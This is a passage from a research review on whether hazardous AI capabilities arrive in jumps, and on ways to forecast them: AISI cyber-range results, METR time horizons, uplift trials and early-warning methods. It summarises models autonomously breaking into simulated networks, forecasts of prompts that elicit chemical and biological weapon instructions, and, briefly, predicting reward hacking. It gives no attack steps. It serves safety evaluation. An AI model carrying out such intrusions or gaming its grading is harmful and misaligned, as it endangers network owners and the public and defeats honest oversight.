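*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports a pattern "consistent with a critical-slowing-down picture" in ten grokking runs. The time left before grokking was proportional to the 1.65th power of the distance between an internal measure and a threshold, and this formula explained about half of the variation in that time. But the formula implies that the measure speeds up as it approaches the threshold, and the experiments did not include disturbing the networks and timing their recovery. No published study appears to have timed such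 a recovery in a language model.

### Hidden Markov models of training runs

Visser and Speekenbrink used hidden Markov models to infer which strategy a person was using from a series of answers. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, applied the same kind of model to neural networks, but used the networks' parameters instead of answers. For each copy of a network saved during training, they calculated 14 statistics of its parameters, such as their average size and spread, and the model assigned the copy to one of a few hidden states.

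In 40 training runs on modular addition, a grokking task, networks took several routes through the hidden states. Runs that passed through certain optional states took longer to generalize. After Hu and colleagues added a standard stabilizing component and used smaller batches, the networks learned about 30 times faster and all followed a single route. The detours therefore came from the training method and were not necessary for learning the task. Five runs of the language model BERT took two different routes through the hidden states, although the loss fell at about the same rate in all five.

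Van der Wal and colleagues fitted such models to their 50 Pythia runs, with five states for each model size. All but two runs went through the states in the same order without going back. Those two, which also had sudden spikes in their loss, departed from this sequence long before their test scores dropped. But the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final performance reliably from the states.

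An orderly sequence of states is poor evidence of stages, because a hidden Markov model divides any series into states, even a smooth one. Hu and colleagues describe the training of their standard image classifier as smooth, yet the method divided it into five states. In the smallest Pythia models, the state changed on average at about steps 5,000, 38,000, 72,000 and 108,000. The intervals between these changes are almost equal, as one would expect if the method were dividing a steady drift.

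Visser and Speekenbrink guarded against this by comparing their two-state model with a smooth one, but Hu and colleagues compared theirs only with other methods that sort copies into groups. Hu and colleagues' states also describe the network's parameters, whose average size can change without a change in any skill. A study closer to the human ones would fit the model to a network's answers on one skill over closely spaced copies, and compare it with a smooth learning curve. No published study appears to have done this for a language model.

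## Do hazardous abilities jump from one model release to the next?

People who test models for hazardous capabilities usually get a finished or nearly finished model, then a few months later another that differs in many ways, rather than closely spaced snapshots of one model during training. The sharpest published contrast between two such models comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before and after release.

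AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model must break into and take over without human help. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports results for AISI's hardest range so far. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

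Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. Even if Sol had made only three attempts, a random division of the 12 successes and three failures would give Sol all three failures only once in 455 times. Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs also put its true success rate at 78 percent or more, with 95 percent confidence.

That rate applies to one network under particular conditions. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the versions that the public uses. The network followed many standard defensive practices and had no deliberately planted way in, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several things the network lacked, including a security team on watch, cloud systems and real users. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, as if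 an attacker already had a foothold. If Sol had the same extra access, the error does not explain the difference between the models, but it does make the result weaker evidence about networks that a model has to enter from outside.

A count of full successes also cannot show how close Sol came, because a model scores zero whether it fails at the first obstacle or the last. AISI thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

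### Steps completed on an easier network

AISI has published partial scores for an older range, The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and was the first model to finish, in three of ten runs. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

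| Range | Model | Full successes |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

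The first full success on The Last Ones is weak evidence of a jump. If Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were equally able and three of their 20 runs succeeded, all three successes would come from Mythos Preview about one time in ten.

The average step counts can be used to estimate how often each model would finish if reliability had improved gradually. Suppose a model must complete the 32 steps in order, succeeds at each with the same probability p, and stops at the first failure. The average number of steps completed is then p + p² + ... + p³², and the chance of finishing is p³². An average of 16 steps requires p = 0.953, which implies a 21 percent chance of finishing. An average of 22 requires p = 0.976, which implies a 46 percent chance. At those rates, Opus 4.6 would fail all ten runs about 9 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview would finish three or fewer of ten about 25 percent of the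 time. Neither result is unlikely enough to rule out these assumptions, so a gain of about two percentage points in reliability per step could account for both.

Small gains in per-step reliability matter more when an attack has more steps. If an attack requires 30 steps, 90 percent reliability per step gives a 4 percent chance of success, 97 percent gives 40 percent, and 99 percent gives 74 percent. The same calculation applies to exact-match scoring, where every token must be correct.

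None of this shows that the number of steps completed rose smoothly, since two averages can't show the shape of the rise between them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, describes the results of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as among the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began. Partial credit makes the change from one model to the next look smaller, but six extra steps out of 32 is still a large gain for models released about two months apart.

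### Retries and shared causes of failure

Steps in a real attack are not independent, and p³⁰ can greatly underestimate or overestimate the chance of success. As with the ten-step attack, it is too low for a model that notices its mistakes and tries again, since one independent second try per step raises each step's reliability from 90 to 99 percent. Retries take computing time, which is one reason results depend on how much of it a model is allowed. On The Last Ones, models kept making progress as their token use rose towards AISI's limit of 100 million per run.

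A second try helps much less when the failures share a cause. A model that misunderstands a network's layout may fail at several steps for that reason, and will probably repeat the mistake when it tries again.

A single hard step can also make most attacks fail. Suppose a model succeeds 99.9 percent of the time on 29 of an attack's 30 steps and 10 percent of the time on the remaining one. Its average reliability per step is 96.9 percent, from which the simple formula predicts that 39 percent of attacks succeed, but only 9.7 percent do. If the next model also handles the hard step 99.9 percent of the time, 97 percent of its attacks succeed. The jump comes from a single skill, and it could not have been predicted from scores on the other 29 steps.

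AISI's ranges seem to have such sticking points. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in one part of Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with public weights, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI notes that these records cannot show whether a model stalls because it lacks the security skill for that step or because it cannot sustain a long plan. Testers can at least record where each run ended. If most runs fail at the same step, average reliability is a poor basis for a forecast.

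### Novices in a laboratory

There is a similar contrast in biology between partial and complete success. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together stand in for the work of producing a virus. Some could use language models and the others only the internet.

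The core workflow was completed by 5.2 percent of the group with language models and 6.6 percent of the internet group. The language-model group did better at growing cells, one of the individual tasks (69 versus 55 percent), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). That group also tended to get further through the intermediate steps of each task.

So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. With about 76 people per group, it would usually fail to detect a rise in completion from 5 to 10 percent. The result also applies only to models from mid-2025. A later trial with stronger models might find a large difference in completion. To anyone who had read only the first trial's main result, dangerous help would seem to have arrived suddenly, even though the results on intermediate steps had already given weak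 evidence of a benefit.

### METR's time horizon

Scores on one network or workflow are hard to compare with scores on another. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, puts many tasks on a common scale by timing how long they take human experts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which it would succeed half the time. METR estimates this by fitting a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of task length, which can be written as

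P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs, h is the 50 percent horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 5 hours and β = 1, the model succeeds on 83 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of 20-hour tasks. On the same curve, its 80 percent horizon is 1.25 hours.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's estimate of the time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, as 4.9 hours. A year later, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could finish software tasks that take a person about a working week. If a working week is 40 hours, the time horizon doubled three times in about a year.

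The trend has become steeper. METR's original estimate, from models released between 2019 and early 2025, was a doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth per year. For models since late 2024, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data, using the 80 percent horizon. Faisal puts the latest figure at 3.6 months, or tenfold growth per year. This is a change in the rate of growth rather than a jump in level. After a single jump, later models would improve at the old pace from a higher starting point, whereas after a change in rate they would keep moving further from the old trend line. Telling the two apart takes several releases.

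AISI's results on its cyber tasks do not settle whether hazardous abilities jump between releases. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon on these tasks doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and in May AISI could not say whether these results were a one-off or the start of a faster trend. On METR's software tasks, including Mythos Preview shortened the estimated doubling time only slightly, from 4.2 to 4 months.

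The estimates are least certain for the strongest models. Metavert gives a 95 percent interval for Opus 4.5 of 2.7 to 10.4 hours, a range of almost two doublings, or about eight months of progress at the recent pace. All models take the same tasks, so they share some of this error, and comparisons between them are more reliable than the interval suggests. But once a model solves nearly every task, its horizon lies beyond the longest one, and estimating it means extrapolating the curve. AISI's longest cyber task takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and its score would have been the same with a horizon of 20 hours or 200.

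METR has responded by adding longer tasks. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a new set of tasks, and most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still described capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that equal multiples of human time are equal steps in difficulty. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A steadily improving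 model would move quickly through the first range and then seem to slow down. This can distort the earlier part of the trend, but not the growth since Opus 4.5, because that model was already well past 30 minutes.

The time horizon can grow smoothly even when success on single tasks changes abruptly. In the example with β = 1, raising the success rate on tasks of a given length from 5 to 95 percent takes 8.5 doublings, or almost three years at four months each. The success rate on the single task Zero Energy rose from 0 to 100 percent within about four months. METR's curve averages over tasks that take people the same time but differ in difficulty for AI, so it is flatter than the curve for any one task, just as a group's learning curve is flatter than those of its members.

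### What could cause a jump between releases?

The published results rule out chance as the explanation for the jump on Zero Energy, and a larger token budget as the explanation for the jump on The Last Ones. They also show that test ceilings and floors change the apparent size of a jump. They do not show whether the newer model gained a skill or the older model already had it and testing failed to elicit it, nor do they show what happened between releases.

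Releases are few and irregular, so outside testers may miss the intermediate stages, as researchers do when they visit an infant once a month. AISI saw one such stage when it received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the earlier version. If the two versions were equally able, a gap at least this large in the newer one's favor would still appear about 18 percent of the time. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and AISI concluded that notable jumps do not always require a new release. Only OpenAI can test the copies of GPT-6 Astra it saved during training to see whether any of them solved Zero Energy in some runs but not others.

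Differences in elicitation may explain part of the jump. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers all three models on the same range, which removes many of the differences between separate studies. But the same prompts and tools can suit one model better than another. A fairer comparison would give testers as much time to improve Sol's prompts and tools as a determined attacker would spend. If Sol then succeeded in some runs, part of the jump would have come from the prompts and tools used in the earlier test.

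A tester's limit on computing time per attempt can produce a jump. On The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both had up to 100 million tokens per run, so the difference between them did not come from a larger allowance. On Zero Energy, Constantin reports a median time to success of 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, at median costs of $429 and $168. Had AISI stopped every run after 24 hours, GPT-6 Astra would have failed more than half the time and GPT-6.2 Astra would have succeeded more than half the time. The test would have shown a jump between two models that can both solve the range given enough time. It is unclear how much of Sol's failure was due to such a limit. Testers could find out by plotting success against spending for each model, as AISI does with steps on The Last Ones.

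The size of the apparent jump also depends on how difficult the test is. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, compares Sol with GPT-6 Astra on several sets of tasks. The average success rate rose from 94 to 100 percent on short network-attack tasks and from 85 to 100 percent on finding and exploiting software flaws, but Sol's scores had left little room for improvement on either. On avoiding detection, where there was much more room, the score rose only from 51 to 52 percent. Scores increased sharply on FrontierCyber, Irregular's hardest set, and on Zero Energy they went from zero for Sol to 100 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Someone who saw only one of these results could conclude that the new model was barely better or far better, depending on the test.

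Although Sol scored zero on Zero Energy, it could do some other difficult security work. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that it had solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges and seven of 11 long attack scenarios at least once. Irregular still saw no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on a fully hardened target.

The best evidence for a new skill is how the Astra models worked. AISI reports that they treated the network as an open research problem, formed and tested hypotheses, and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before, but its earlier ranges all had a planted route, so earlier models had less need to work this way. Sol did face Zero Energy, and comparing its records with GPT-6 Astra's could show whether Sol tried the same approach and carried it out badly or never tried it.

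The timing of the April results is weak evidence against the idea that a discovery unique to one model explains them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that sceptics of the claims about Mythos Preview have pointed out that GPT-5.5 matches it on a range of cyber benchmarks. Two developers are more likely to reach the same level at about the same time through general progress than through separate lucky breaks, though both may have started using a similar training method.

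Even if Sol lacked a skill entirely and GPT-6 Astra has it in full, the skill did not necessarily come through a stage transition. Whether it did depends on whether a model could have stayed at an intermediate level of the skill, and we can't determine that by comparing the two finished models.

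## Can a jump be forecast before it happens?

Comparing two finished models reveals a jump only after it has happened. Since 2023, researchers have developed several ways to predict a model's scores before it is trained. Each method assumes something about how skills grow, and if that assumption is wrong, the method may give a precise forecast of no change just before a jump.

### From computing power to loss to score

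A developer who knows how much computing power the next model will get can predict its loss from a scaling law. A second curve, fitted to smaller models, then turns the predicted loss into a test score. A common choice is

y = a × e^(cx) + b

where x is the loss, y is the score, and a, b and c are constants. The method assumes that one smooth formula covers both the small models and the large one.

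The first step has become more reliable. *Small-Scale Experiments* traces many failed scaling laws to badly chosen training settings, such as the learning rate. The researchers fitted a law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million. They could not estimate the law reliably with 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, but with 256 it was accurate. They still warn that small errors compound when someone extrapolates the loss.

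The second step fails more often. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examined individual multiple-choice questions across five families of open models. On one set of science questions, the log probability of the correct answer correlated closely with training compute (above 0.75) for about 90 percent of the questions. That share fell to 40 percent when the measure was how the model divided its probability among the listed options. Scoring answers as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

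Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to forecast because it depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the correct one. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. If three wrong options share the rest equally, each has 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If one wrong option has all of the remaining 0.6, the model answers incorrectly. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question, and the errors do not cancel when averaged over many questions. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows, which might make such forecasts possible. But for any given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several powers of ten.

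The choice of text for measuring the loss matters too. Lourie and colleagues, who found predictable scores on only 39 percent of tasks, compared two collections of training text on a test of answering questions in conversation. Which collection looked better depended on whether they measured the loss on web text or computer code.

### Measuring tiny success rates

A model that fails a hundred times may still succeed once in ten thousand attempts. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) looked for these rare successes by randomly sampling the model's answers to each problem until one or two were correct, up to a limit of about 100,000. They estimated the success rate as successes divided by attempts. Stopping at the first success tends to overestimate small rates, because a lucky early success produces a very high estimate. If the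 true rate is 0.001, the estimates average about 0.007.

To extrapolate the rate, Hu and colleagues assume that the loss on every token of a correct answer falls towards zero as the same power of the model's size N. Multiplying the token probabilities gives

success rate = e^(−c / N^α)

Suppose a model with 100 million parameters succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and one with 1 billion succeeds once in 1,000. The formula then predicts success rates of 1.6 percent at 10 billion parameters, 8 percent at 100 billion and 22 percent at 1 trillion. A tester who made only 100 attempts with each of the first two models would probably see no successes.

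Hu and colleagues trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the scores of a model with 2.4 billion. On a set of programming problems, they predicted 5.987 percent and the model scored 5.990 percent. On three other tests, their predictions were off by 2, 3 and 19 percent of the actual score. These forecasts treated each problem separately and used the loss to fill in for the hardest ones. A simpler fit to the average success rate was off by 9 to 21 percent. These were easy forecasts to make, since the largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next largest.

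The formula did worse on eight tasks that test whether a model can pick up unusual patterns from examples in the prompt. On five, success grew faster than the formula predicted. On the other three, the smallest models had no successes to measure, even after 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues could fit the faster curves afterwards but had not predicted them. They suggest that a network may contain two mechanisms for the same task, one of which improves faster as the network gets larger.

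In the example above, a second mechanism might succeed once in a million attempts at 1 billion parameters and 25 percent of the time at 100 billion. A forecaster with models of up to 1 billion parameters would see only the first mechanism and predict 8 percent.

Heavy sampling doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, where guessing hides rare successes, and it is expensive for long tasks. The median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes on Zero Energy was $168. At that price per attempt, 100,000 attempts would cost about $17 million.

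### Bringing the jump forward

Fine-tuning can help even when every available model scores at chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, noticed that after fine-tuning on a task, scores begin to rise in weaker models than before. More training examples move this starting point further. They describe the pattern with two formulas:

score = A × max(E(D) − L, 0) + B

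E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

L is a model's loss before fine-tuning, B is the score of a model that has not begun to improve, and E(D) is the loss at which scores begin to rise after fine-tuning on D examples. The forecaster fine-tunes weak models on different amounts of data and fits the constants. Setting D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt then gives the loss at which models should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

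Snell and colleagues fitted the formulas to saved copies of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked them against models with 7 and 13 billion. The predicted start of the jump was within 0.1 nats of the real one on all four tests. On MMLU and school mathematics problems, they could successfully forecast the jump from models trained with about a quarter of the compute it required. On the other two tests, they needed models with about half.

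An error of 0.1 nats is large when converted to model size. For a set of difficult programming problems, Snell and colleagues predicted that Llama 2 models would begin to succeed at a loss about 0.15 nats below that of the largest, 70-billion-parameter model. They estimated that reaching this loss would take a model with about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. By the same conversion, 0.1 nats is a two- to threefold difference in size. Nobody could check the forecast, because Meta never trained a Llama 2 model that large.

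It is unclear why fine-tuning moves the starting point. It may speed up a change that more pretraining would also produce, or it may bring out a skill the model already has. If the model already has the skill, the method reveals a hazard in the present model as well as a future one. The method also requires examples of the task, often several hundred, so using it for a hazardous capability means deliberately training a model to be dangerous. Snell and colleagues expect the method to work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

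### Trends in general ability

Forecasters can also use models that others have already trained. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard tests. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, so three numbers per model captured about 97 percent of the variation in scores. The first number, a kind of general ability, captured nearly 80 percent alone. Within each family, these numbers rose in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. To forecast scores on a new task, the paper fits an S-shaped curve relating the three numbers to those scores.

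Ruan and colleagues fitted such curves to weaker models and tested them on stronger ones. On four BIG-bench tasks known for jumps, the curves predicted the rise much better than training compute did. They also published forecasts for future models, which held up when they checked 20 later models, including a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. Their evidence on agents is much thinner, because the held-out models were only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 on another.

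The method needs at least a few models that score slightly above chance, and small errors in their scores can change the forecast a lot. On an S-shaped curve, each further unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. Suppose one model scores 1 percent and another, one unit of ability higher, scores 2 percent. The curve then reaches 50 percent after another 5.5 units. If the first model had scored 0.5 percent, it would take only 2.8 units. In a test with 200 attempts, the difference between 0.5 and 1 percent is a single success.

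Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, extended this approach to agents. They assumed that general ability rises at a steady rate and that agents' scores follow an S-shaped curve as general ability rises. They measured general ability by Chatbot Arena ratings, which come from users' votes on pairs of answers. When they tried the method on past models and ordinary benchmarks, its forecasts typically missed the best models' scores by 9.5 percentage points. Some of these trials covered as little as two months, so they are weak evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead.

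Pimpale and colleagues forecast that by January 2026 agents would fix 54 percent of the software bugs in a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified with a simple setup of tools and prompts, and 87 percent with the best setup available. Anthropic reported a score of 80.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, close to the higher forecast. The setup had also made a large difference for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved about 33 percent of the problems with the simple one and 62 percent with the best public one. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that agents would reach 90 percent in March 2026 with a strong setup and in January 2028 with a simple one.

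The forecast was much less certain for research skills. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, the 95 percent interval for matching human experts ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to help much in deciding when to have safeguards ready.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a similar method for hazards. It would use public benchmark scores to predict uplift, meaning how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm. Researchers would run slow, expensive trials with human participants only as spot checks or when the forecast crossed a threshold. The proposed formula is a weighted sum of benchmark scores, and estimating the weights would require trial results from many models, because two or three trials could not determine the weights of ten benchmarks.

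### Rare behaviour in an existing model

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly because more people start using a model. A developer may test a thousand prompts without getting a dangerous answer, but users send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability p that the model will give such an answer to each test prompt. They convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores. According to extreme-value theory, the mathematics of record highs and lows, the highest score should often rise in proportion to the logarithm of the number of prompts.

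Suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts has a p of one in a million, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in prompts then reduces −log p by a third. The forecast p for the most dangerous prompt is 0.2 percent among 10,000 prompts, 1.7 percent among 100,000 and 6.5 percent among a million.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how likely the most effective prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 was to elicit the instructions. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, although 72 percent were within a factor of ten. About a third were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

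These tests mostly measured how likely a model was to produce one fixed sentence. In a smaller test, any answer that contained a key term for the substance counted as a success. In that test, the method correctly predicted in 75 percent of cases whether at least one prompt would succeed more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues assume that later prompts come from the same mix as the test prompts. An attacker who studies the model's refusals and adapts to them breaks that assumption. The forecast also applies only to the model they tested, so it doesn't predict what a larger model will learn.

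### Warning signs during training

A developer can also watch for signs inside a network while it trains. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) uses an earlier change in the network's mechanism to forecast when induction heads will form in individual training runs. The forecasts give a range of likely times and passed a blind test that the researchers specified in advance.

The researchers also trained networks that lacked the data or design needed to develop the ability, and counted how often the warning sign appeared anyway. These false alarms matter when most of the skills being monitored are not about to appear. Suppose 5 of 100 skills are about to appear, and a sign flags 4 of them but also flags 19 of the other 95. Then only 4 of the 23 alarms are real.

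Like the internal progress measures for grokking, this sign depends on a mechanism that researchers already understood. A statistical model can sometimes predict a behavior without a full explanation of its cause. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites one that uses measurements from training to predict reward hacking, in which an AI model exploits flaws in how its work is graded. Given one case that later involves reward hacking and one that does not, the statistical model assigns the first a higher risk score 82 percent of the time.

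The order in which models learn skills might also give some warning. If models usually learn a simple skill before a more complex one, a model that has learned the simple skill is probably closer to learning the complex one. But Liu and colleagues found enough exceptions to this order that a tester who waited for every component skill to appear before testing for the complex one would sometimes be too late.

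#### Slow recovery and rising variance

Critical slowing down seems to offer a warning without any knowledge of the mechanism. As recovery from disturbances slows before a jump, scores should vary more, and each score should resemble the previous one more closely. If recovery takes a time τ, the variance is proportional to τ, and the correlation between measurements separated by a time Δt is

correlation = e^(−Δt/τ)

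In the cusp example with b = 2, the jump comes at a = 1.09. The signs would look like this:

| Control variable a | Recovery time τ | Variance, relative to a = 0 | Correlation, tests 1 time unit apart | Correlation, tests 10 units apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| 1.08 | 3.4 | about 14 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

Most of the change comes late, so someone who tests too rarely sees almost no rise in the correlation. The variance still rises, but it can also rise during a gradual change or when the tests get noisier, so it can give false alarms. A jump can also be missed. *Transitions in complex systems* explains that strong random disturbances can push the learner out of its current state before that state has become much less stable.

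Psychologists have hoped to use these signs to predict events such as a relapse into depression. Dablander and colleagues (2023) warn in *Anticipating Critical Transitions in Psychological Systems Using Early Warning Signals* that the method requires the system to approach the tipping point slowly and to be measured often. Psychological data seldom meet these conditions. The signs also cannot be used to predict a change caused by an outside shock, because the valley need not flatten beforehand.

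In one respect, the method suits neural networks better than children, because a developer can disturb many copies of the same saved model and time their recovery. It could therefore give warning of a jump within a training run. It is much less promising for forecasting jumps across model sizes, because each model starts from scratch and has no earlier state to recover to.

### The record of human forecasters

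People can combine this evidence with their own judgement, but their record of forecasting hazardous capabilities is poor. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts in biology and biosecurity and forecasters with a record of accuracy estimated when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. Most did not expect this before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 reached that level in April 2025, within months of when they made their forecasts.

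The median expert in the study put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched the virologists on the test. Because the experts expected AI to reach that score years later than it did, they also underestimated the risk, judging by their own estimates.

The mistake concerns one question about one test, and it is not evidence that the skill arrived in a jump, because a forecaster who does not know how well current models score can be wrong by years even when the trend is smooth. A high score on the test also does not establish the hazard. In the mid-2025 laboratory trial with novices, access to language models did not increase the share of people who completed the core workflow.

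### If the skill is all-or-none

Suppose a network either has a hazardous skill or lacks it, and acquires it only above a certain size. A forecasting method fails silently if, in this situation, it still produces a confident forecast that is too low. Better measurement doesn't solve the problem, because in the all-or-none model behind the stationarity test, the success rate stays flat until the learner acquires the skill, leaving no trend to extrapolate.

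| Method | Result for an all-or-none skill |
|---|---|
| Compute to loss to score | Fails silently, unless earlier models trained on the same text have revealed the loss at which the skill appears |
| Heavy sampling | Fails silently: finds no successes, or fits the trend of a different mechanism |
| Fine-tuning | May work, if fine-tuning can produce the skill in a smaller model |
| General ability | Fails silently for the first model with the skill, but may help to predict which later models will have it |
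| Trends in agents' scores | May predict the average correctly and still miss the skill |
| Rare behaviour | Works for a skill the model already has, if the test prompts can bring it out |
| Known internal precursor | Works, if the precursor comes early enough |
| Slow recovery | May work within one training run, if the skill arrives through a stage transition |

Fine-tuning has an advantage over the other methods that rely only on scores, because the forecaster tries to produce the skill instead of waiting for it. Failure is also easier to notice, because if no fine-tuned model rises above chance, the forecaster has no starting point to fit and knows that the method has produced no forecast. That result is not evidence that the skill is far away. The method is still untested on all-or-none skills, since the scores in Snell and colleagues' four tests climbed gradually once they had begun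 to rise.

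## What should early warning look like on each view?

Early warning means evidence that a hazardous capability is near, obtained soon enough for the developer to add safeguards, such as filters on a model's answers or better protection of its parameters against theft. If the capability grows gradually, the developer can calculate how far below the dangerous level to set a warning threshold so that there is time to add them. But there may be no partial ability to measure beforehand if the capability appears in a jump.

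### A safety margin for continuous growth

Suppose that an ability doubles every D months, that the developer runs tests every T months, and that safeguards take S months to build. In the worst case, the developer's best model passes the alarm level the day after a test. The developer finds out T months later and needs another S months for the safeguards. By then ability has grown by a factor of

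2^((T + S) / D)

If time horizons double every four months, tests run every three months and safeguards take three months to build, time horizons can grow by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, before a test detects the increase and safeguards are ready. The alarm threshold therefore has to be set at about a third of the dangerous level. For example, if the danger begins at a time horizon of 20 hours, the threshold has to be about seven hours.

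| Doubling time (months) | Time between tests (months) | Time to build safeguards (months) | Growth before protection | Alarm level, as a share of the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 1.8-fold | 55% |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 2.8-fold | 35% |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2.0-fold | 50% |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1.7-fold | 59% |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 8-fold | 13% |

Building safeguards a month faster helps as much as shortening the interval between tests by a month. A developer who tests every three months with safeguards already built can tolerate a later alarm than one who tests monthly but needs three months to build them.

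The calculation assumes a steady growth rate. If growth becomes twice as fast, the factor rises from 2.8 to 8, and a developer who had set the alarm at a third of the dangerous level could have a model at 2.8 times the dangerous level before the safeguards are ready. Growth has sped up by nearly this much before. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) links the change to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. On three of four measures, these models brought both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast, and a safety margin has to cover both. The three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so progress in laboratory skills may not have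 sped up as much.

The alarm threshold also needs a margin for measurement error. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of METR's confidence interval was about 2.1 times its estimate of the time horizon. Allowing for an error of that size lowers the threshold from a third of the dangerous level to about a sixth.

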